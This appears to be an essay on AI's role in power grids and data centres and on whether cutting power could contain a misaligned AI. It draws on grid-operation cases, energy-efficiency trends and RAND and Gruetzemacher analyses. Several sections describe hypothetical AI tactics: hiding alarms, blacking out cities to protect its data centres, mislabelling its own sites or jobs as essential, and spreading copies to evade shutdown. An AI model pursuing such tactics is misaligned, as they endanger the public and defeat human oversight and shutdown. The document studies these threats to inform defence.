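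AI also controls large numbers of small devices. A virtual power plant is a group of batteries, car chargers and air conditioners that software manages as if they were one power station. Xinhua reports that China's virtual power plants could adjust about 20.4 gigawatts by the end of June 2026. In Shenzhen, a predicted overload automatically triggers a request to the companies that run these plants. At a charging station in Chengdu, AI will decide when connected cars charge or return power to the grid, within limits that the cars' owners set.

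Five southern Chinese provinces had about 87 gigawatts of small-scale solar by September, and their grid company often can't see what those panels are doing or send them commands, according to 经济参考报's *电力如何被调度？* (2026). As grids take on millions of such devices, operators will have to leave more of the individual decisions to software, because people could not direct that many devices by telephone.

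Power plants also use AI for both advice and control. At Martin Lake, a coal plant in Texas, a neural network suggested more efficient settings every 30 minutes, and operators decided whether to use them. GE sells software that automatically adjusts the fuel and flame temperature of gas turbines within set limits. Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, has used generative AI to search its documents, not to operate the reactor.

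AI's role in real-time control is still small. *Market Insight*, from the research and advisory firm Verdantix, finds that utilities are quickly adopting AI for forecasting and planning but using it much less for autonomous control, because of security, regulatory and operational risks. Chinese industry insiders also expect people to keep making the key dispatch decisions for a long time.

A team led by Zhu Jizhong at South China University of Technology wants to go further, in three stages. First, separate agents would handle jobs such as forecasting and accident analysis. The second stage would connect agents across different control desks, and in the third, a hierarchy of agents would run dispatch from start to finish under human supervision. The team would expand the agents' control gradually, beginning with low-risk work, and people could take over at any stage, according to 朱 (2026),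 in *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架*.

### Cooling and power inside data centers

AI has had more freedom inside data centers. In 2016 Google's AI company DeepMind announced that machine learning had reduced the energy used to cool a Google data center by up to 40 percent. At first the system recommended settings and staff decided whether to apply them. By 2018, a newer version controlled the cooling directly at several sites. Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of different settings and chose the most efficient combination that met its safety limits. Each site's own control system checked the chosen settings before applying them.

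Staff could leave AI mode at any time and return the cooling to conventional rules. The local system would also switch back automatically if the AI broke a safety limit. This is a good override for the cooling, but it doesn't stop the servers.

Other companies now use similar controllers. Meta trained one in a simulator to adjust the airflow in its data centers. Phaidra, which former DeepMind engineers helped found, sells cooling control to other operators. Both systems work through a building's ordinary controls, so staff can still return to manual or conventional settings. Power equipment relies less on AI, and the switch to backup power follows preset rules.

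Software can also move or slow down the computing itself. Since 2020, Google has shifted some non-urgent tasks to hours when cleaner electricity is available. In 2025 it agreed with two American utilities to reduce its machine learning work when their grids were under strain. That year the startup Emerald AI tested similar software on 256 chips in Phoenix and cut their power use by 25 percent for three hours. Users had marked in advance how much delay was acceptable for each job.

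This kind of flexibility could be more useful against a dangerous AI than an order to use backup generators, because it makes the chips do less work. But the data center's owner controls the software and the labels that mark which work is urgent. An AI that had taken over the scheduler could label its own work urgent and delay everyone else's.

### The rules on human approval

NERC's reliability standards require American grid operators to put certified people in the control room jobs that keep the grid stable, and to plan for losing the main control center. They don't require a person to approve every action that software takes. The European Union's AI Act classifies AI safety components in the electricity supply as high-risk, and it requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can override or stop them.

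The most detailed advice is in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which America's CISA, Australia's ACSC and allied security agencies published in December 2025. The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They say each AI system should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation, and that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. They also want equipment makers to let operators switch off AI features. The guidance is voluntary, however.

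Human oversight can range from approving every action to stepping in only when something looks wrong. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose four modes of oversight and match them to types of infrastructure by task complexity and the harm a failure could cause. They argue that AI handles familiar kinds of uncertainty well but struggles with cascading failures unlike those in its training data. A grid operator would most want a person in charge during such a failure, but that is also when there is the least time to get human approval.

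### Carnegie's warning about the closing window

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study based on a year of research, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that AI is becoming essential to running the American grid, while AI itself depends on the grid, water and telecommunications. A failure on either side could therefore spread to the other. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course.

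As part of their evidence, Pendleton and colleagues note that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They think utilities are repeating this pattern with AI, at higher stakes. They recommend that governments and companies now apply proven methods for making new technology resilient, before AI is so deeply built into these systems that changing course becomes too expensive.

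The comparison with the internet supports their point about timing, because utilities found it much harder to secure their connections later than it would have been at the start. The comparison is weaker evidence that people are already losing control. In California, Hangzhou and Xiong'an, a person still makes the decision, though it is less certain that this person could make a good one without the AI.

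### How the check can fail with staff still in place

In Shenzhen, AI filters the local grid's 20,000 to 30,000 daily alarms before they reach the dispatchers. One dispatcher used to monitor an average of 750 signals a day and now sees fewer than 50. This probably makes him better at his job, since people miss things when they have to read hundreds of alarms. But if the AI filtered out evidence of a real fault or of tampering, he might have no reason to look for it.

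Ordinary software has already left grid operators unaware of a growing failure. On August 14, 2003, the alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. Control room staff did not realize it for almost an hour and a half, while power lines failed. Other companies had phoned with warnings, but the operators trusted their own screens. The Northeast blackout followed that afternoon. The alarm failure was an accident, but a hostile AI could choose which alarms to hide and make the rest look normal.

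One defense is to give staff information that doesn't pass through the AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check the AI's output against separate temperature, vibration and voltage readings, or their own senses. In a control room, this could be as simple as a few meters wired directly to important lines.

Staff can also lose the ability to work without AI. A dispatcher who no longer reviews switching tickets will gradually get worse at spotting a dangerous one. *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (Price, 2026), a RAND commentary, cites the programming language COBOL as a warning. Many government systems still depended on COBOL long after most programmers had stopped learning it. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep paying unemployment benefits.

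Price recommends training programs to maintain a reserve of people with essential skills. He also doubts confident predictions about which jobs will disappear, noting that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. If young people believe a similar prediction about grid operators, a shortage of operators could develop even if AI never becomes able to replace them.

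Finally, data centers can change their power use so quickly that operators have trouble responding in real time, according to Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*. Similarly, CISA and ASD's ACSC say that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before operators notice it.

People can control machines that react faster than they do, however. Nobody can react as fast as a relay, but engineers choose its settings in advance and can test it. They could limit an AI in the same way, for example by letting it adjust a power plant's output by no more than 5 percent and enforcing the limit with a separate device. Operators also had time to act after the largest data center disconnection in Virginia, when they rebalanced the grid in nine minutes.

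### Ukraine's return to manual control

The best evidence that people can take a grid back from hostile control comes from Ukraine. On December 23, 2015, attackers gained control of systems at three regional power companies and opened breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The companies stopped using their remote controls and sent crews to close the breakers by hand. They restored power within about six hours but had to work with damaged control systems for months.

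The attackers had disabled some of the software, but the breakers still had manual controls and the workers knew how to use them. An AI that took over a control room would face the same problem, because it could not physically stop a worker from operating a breaker by hand and then disconnecting the breaker's remote control.

The attack was limited, though. The rest of Ukraine's grid was working, so crews had a live supply to reconnect to, and the attackers did not keep fighting for weeks across the whole country. A larger return to manual work would also need a lot of people. Hangzhou's grid has 505 substations. A week has 168 hours, so it takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each to keep one person at a substation at all times:

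505 × 4.2 ≈ 2,100 workers

That is enough for only one person at each site in one city. Crews could visit the less important substations in turn, but they would still need telephones or radios to coordinate, and an AI that could imitate a dispatcher's voice might send them false orders. Utilities could prepare by running part of the grid by hand for a few hours each year and agreeing on passwords for emergency calls.

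### An AI that cuts off people

An AI in control of the grid could use it against people. It might black out a city and offer to restore power if officials left its data center alone. It might also cut off particular homes, since most in the United States have smart meters and utilities can disconnect many of them remotely.

The AI would have an advantage in such a contest. Many data centers have backup generators or their own power plants, while most homes have no backup. Officials under pressure from millions of people without heat or water might give in before the data centers ran out of fuel.

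But the threat works only while the AI controls the breakers. Crews could restore power by hand, as they did in Ukraine. They could also replace or bypass the meters, though that would take much longer. A very large blackout could hurt the AI too, by interrupting its gas supply and communications. Carrying out the threat would also show everyone that the AI was hostile, which might settle the argument over whether to shut it down.

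A misaligned AI might protect its power supply for longer with a less visible strategy. When the grid runs short of power, dispatchers decide which districts to disconnect, and they may increasingly rely on an AI's plan. The AI could protect its own data centers by classifying them as essential or overstating the damage from cutting them off, and the plan would look like ordinary emergency management. To prevent this, a regulator could approve the list of protected sites in advance and keep a paper copy in the control room.

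## Would a dangerous AI still need a large power supply?

Cutting a site's power works best against an AI that needs a large site, because large sites are easy to find. Training a frontier model still requires a large site, but running a copy of the finished model takes about as much power as charging an electric car. The power needed for a given level of ability is also falling.

### Training, one copy and many copies

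The largest training run up to August 2026 drew more than 100 megawatts, about twenty times as much as GPT-3 needed in 2020, according to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, a chart that uses Epoch AI's database. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI helped write, forecast that the largest runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. Reaching even 4 gigawatts would require the power draw of the largest run to double about every ten months. It has doubled about every 17 months since GPT-3, although the chart may understate recent growth because companies publish little about their newest models.

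Running a model takes far less power. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, for computing power equal to about 1.74 million H100s. That is 1.1 kilowatts per chip, or about 9 kilowatts for eight, which is similar to the figure for a single server.

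The largest models may not fit on one such server. The biggest model that anyone can download has about 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At one byte each, they take up 1.6 terabytes of memory, and a server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes. Running that model would take three of these servers, which together draw about 30 kilowatts, or one newer server with more memory.

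A typical modern American house has a 200-amp connection at 240 volts, which can carry 48 kilowatts. A 10-kilowatt server would use about a fifth of that capacity. It would use as much electricity as eight average households and give off as much heat as several electric heaters, but the utility would not have to build anything to supply it.

A busy server can also run many copies at once. The IEA estimates that the chips use about 50 watt-hours per request when an AI agent reasons through a task. If the task takes 15 minutes, that copy draws an average of 200 watts. At that rate, 100 megawatts would run half a million copies.

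Nobody knows how many copies of an AI would be enough to threaten humanity. An AI that had to win by outnumbering people, as Holden Karnofsky imagines, might need millions of copies, and therefore hundreds of megawatts or more. A much more capable AI might need only a few servers.

### Why the same work takes less energy

Newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that this efficiency improves by roughly 40 percent a year, which halves the energy per calculation about every 25 months. OpenAI's fleet improved almost as fast, with power use per H100-equivalent falling from about 1.9 kilowatts at the end of 2023 to 1.1 kilowatts two years later.

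Better algorithms and training data let a small model match an older, larger one. A model with half as many parameters as another of the same design needs roughly half as much calculation for each word it produces.

Developers can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. In September 2024, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Four months later, a version that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger R1 model scored 62 percent, according to data from Epoch AI. The new version needed no more memory, but it wrote out long chains of reasoning, so it used more energy per question.

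Finally, data centers have become better at keeping their chips busy. The software that runs a model groups users' requests, so the chips read the model's parameters from memory once for dozens of users. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues note in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* that public estimates often overlook how efficient large systems are. A single copy of an AI hiding on one server would lose much of this benefit unless it had many tasks to run at once.

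### How fast the energy is falling

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) report the fastest published rate of improvement in algorithms in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They trained a series of small reference models and used them to predict how performance grows with size. For each of 29 open models, they then calculated how many parameters a reference model would need to match it on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They divided that number by the model's actual number of parameters to get its "capability density". For example, a 2-billion-parameter model that performs like a 4-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

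The highest density available grew exponentially:

ln(density) = A × t + B

Density grew by about 0.7% a day, so it doubled about every 99 days, or 3.3 months. For example, a 2.4-billion-parameter model from February 2024 matched a 7-billion-parameter model from September 2023.

In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of energy, 33 times less than a year earlier. That means the energy per prompt halved about every two and a half months. But the typical prompt and the model behind it can both change over a year, so the drop doesn't measure the change in energy needed for a fixed level of ability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for a ChatGPT query. Mytton warns in *Energy use of AI inference* against comparing the two companies' figures, because they measured different workloads and counted different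 equipment.

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a home computer with one gaming chip matched the performance of frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Such a chip cost under $2,500 and drew about 600 watts, less than many microwave ovens.

The true lag may be longer than test scores suggest, because developers of small models often tune them for particular tests. In the same data, Epoch AI lists the original GPT-4, from June 2023, at 1.8 trillion parameters and 31 percent on GPQA Diamond. Ten months later, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium scored 33 percent with 14 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many. But when people compared the models' answers without knowing which was which, they rated GPT-4 clearly higher.

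The 2026 updates cover downloadable models of any size. Epoch AI found in May that these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking and other cyber skills at 6 to 7 months in October. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months. The strongest open models still need servers, so these lags show how soon an ability reaches anyone with the right equipment, not how soon it can run on a gaming chip.

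### From 1 gigawatt to 10 kilowatts

If the power needed for a given ability halves at a steady rate, then after time t it is:

P(t) = P0 × 2^(−t/H)

P0 is the power needed today, and H is the time it takes for that power to halve. Suppose a dangerous ability now needs a 1-gigawatt campus. Running it on one 10-kilowatt server would require 100,000 times less power, or log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 halvings.

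| Halving time | Basis | From 1 gigawatt to 10 kilowatts | From 100 megawatts to 10 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 months | Better chips alone | 35 years | 28 years |
| 12 months | A middle case, for illustration | 17 years | 13 years |
| 3 months | Better chips and the densing rate together | 4 years | 3 years |

The last row adds the two rates of improvement, since 1/25 + 1/3.3 ≈ 1/2.9.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which is a reason for some caution about the fastest case. If the gigawatt campus ran 100,000 copies with human-level abilities, each would use 10 kilowatts. Fitting them all onto one server would leave each copy a tenth of a watt, 200 times less than a brain uses. Physics may allow that, but no brain or machine has come close. Matching the brain's efficiency would take only nine halvings of the power each copy uses. The 100,000 copies would then still need 2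 megawatts, enough to require a small data center, though one that would be fairly easy to overlook.

### Where the trend may fail

Xiao and colleagues measured less than two years of progress, so assuming the same rate for four years would be a long extrapolation. They also note that the rate depends on which tests and reference models they use.

The rate does not hold for knowledge of obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 questions about facts such as a museum's founding year or a little-known researcher's field. A model can't work out the answers, so it has to store them, at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Among 100 open models, newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. An AI that needs a lot of specialist knowledge may therefore stay large, although it could look up many facts online or on a hard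 drive that uses very little power.

Larger models do not always perform better, however. Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Condensing Law of Security Information*, found that mid-sized models were best at spotting security problems in code, network traffic and system logs. They suggest that larger models tend to correct an anomaly internally before they can flag it. This is weak evidence, because the pattern rests on twelve models and concerns detecting attacks, not carrying them out.

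The most dangerous abilities may also appear first in the largest systems. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills when it appeared in April 2026. Small models could catch up later, but Britain's AISI points out that the delay gives defenders time to prepare with the best closed systems.

Longer reasoning can cancel some of the savings. The IEA estimates that an agent uses 50 watt-hours to reason through a task, about 45 times its estimate for a standard request to an agent. If a small model has to reason for hours to match a large model's quick answer, it needs a smaller power supply but may use just as much energy in total.

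### Byrnes's small AI

Steven Byrnes, who criticized Heninger's argument that an AI would doom itself by killing everyone, expects a future kind of AI that learns more like a brain does. He thinks the danger may come from that kind of AI rather than from today's language models, and that it could reach human level or beyond on very little hardware, perhaps a single chip. If he is right, trends in language models would not predict when that would happen, and one new idea could cut the power needed by a factor of thousands within a few years.

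The brain runs on 20 watts, so human-level intelligence at that power is possible. But engineers may not find a way to do it soon, and their first version may be inefficient. A critic who debated Byrnes online expected the first transformative AI to need more computing than Byrnes projects, even if its design was brain-like. Early versions of a technology usually waste a lot of energy, which supports the critic. But the world already has millions of powerful chips, so even a wasteful brain-like AI might find enough of them to run on.

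If Byrnes is right, cutting power to big data centers could miss the dangerous AI. A small group might develop it on a few rented servers, which would draw too little power for a utility to notice.

### Why size still matters

Developers have mostly used efficiency gains to run more copies of their models and build stronger ones. OpenAI's power use roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, even as each task got cheaper. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

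An AI in a contest with people and other AIs would also have an incentive to get more computing power. A misaligned system that fits on one server could keep running there, but a rival with 100,000 servers could test more plans, search more software for flaws and respond faster. The small system would also struggle to train a stronger successor, since the largest training runs draw more than 100 megawatts.

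Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, makes a similar point about defense. He considers a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down and delete a rogue AI. The rogue might have to combine computing power from many hacked devices, while the defenders' system could use whole data centers.

This advantage depends on people having a large AI they can trust. If the misaligned AI is the best model available and already runs in the biggest data centers, it starts with the advantage. Vermeer also doubts that a hunter/killer AI could be both independent enough to win and restricted enough to stay under control. And an attacker can sometimes succeed with much less computing power than the defenders have, because it needs to find only one flaw they missed.

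So even once a misaligned AI could survive a power cut, its need for electricity would probably still limit what it could achieve. Cutting power to the big data center campuses could take away most of its computing while leaving some copies running.

### When only a wide blackout is left

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracked 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing. Even if governments could shut down all 86 at once, more than half of the world's AI computing would remain, much of it in smaller sites that could run a trained model, as Colgan and colleagues point out. If an AI had spread to such sites and to ordinary offices and homes in many countries, nobody would have a full list of places to disconnect. Officials could still ask cloud companies to close accounts and security firms to remove the AI from infected machines. If that failed, only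 cutting everyone's power could reach every copy.

Even a wide blackout would leave some copies running, because data centers have generators and some houses have batteries. A typical 13.5-kilowatt-hour home battery would run a 10-kilowatt server for about 80 minutes, or a gaming computer that draws 800 watts for 17 hours. Rooftop solar panels could recharge it the next day. The blackout would have to last days or weeks to drain most of these supplies, long enough for hospitals to run out of fuel and for water systems to fail. Houses with solar panels could still have power after that.

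Governments would also have trouble keeping such a blackout going. Countries that doubted the threat might refuse to join, and an AI could keep running there.

### RAND's assessment of global options

Vermeer looked at what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity. He left out local measures such as cutting power to data centers, and he assumed the AI could survive without human maintainers.

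One option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear explosion in space produces a burst of energy that can induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. The pulse is strongest over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at more than three-quarters of peak strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150.

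Nobody knows how many computers this would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centers are often built similarly. The pulse might do more damage to power lines and transformers than to the chips. In that case, the main effect would be a wide blackout that operators could not end by closing a breaker.

The attack could also help the AI if some copies survived in shielded buildings or as backups, because it would have destroyed the power and communications people needed to fight it. Other nuclear powers could mistake the launches for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be viable, and that cutting power to a group of data centers or a region would probably be better where officials can identify specific targets.

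Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage. It would not stop a copy from running, but it could keep the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Stop routing traffic between networks.** This would need the cooperation of nearly all the largest network companies, many of them outside the United States.
- **Shut down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses.** Nine of the 12 organizations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
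- **Disconnect the physical links.** The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

Any of these would disrupt banking, public safety and the control of other essential services. People would also have to find and remove the remaining copies without the internet to coordinate them.

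Vermeer finds that none of these options is likely to be reliable. He assumed that one country had to act alone with little warning, so his results are less discouraging for a plan that countries agree on in advance. He recommends such planning and more work on preventing the situation.

### Turning the power back on

In his paper on loss-of-control incidents, Ross Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, from neutralization, which removes the threat. He warns that even after a successful blackout, the AI could start again and use what it had learned from its first attempt if people restored power and networks before finding every stored copy.

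People could reduce this risk by restoring power but leaving networks disconnected. They could also start computers in a restricted "safe mode" to inspect them, or replace the affected equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks replacement would give almost complete confidence that the AI was gone, but he doubts that governments would pay for it unless the incident had come close to destroying humanity. The longer everything seemed normal, the more pressure governments would face to reconnect.

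He also expects responses to escalate abruptly, because an AI that has spread beyond one data center has probably spread well beyond two or three. Officials could go from disconnecting one building to considering measures that affect a whole country. He wants the most severe measures to require very strong evidence and approval from the highest political level. He generally opposes triggering them automatically, because a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe.

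Gruetzemacher's main recommendation is to make society better able to survive a shutdown by protecting food and medicine supplies and adding backup power. Leaders who expected people to get through a blackout would be more willing to order one, so an AI planning a takeover would have less reason to assume that they would refuse to.
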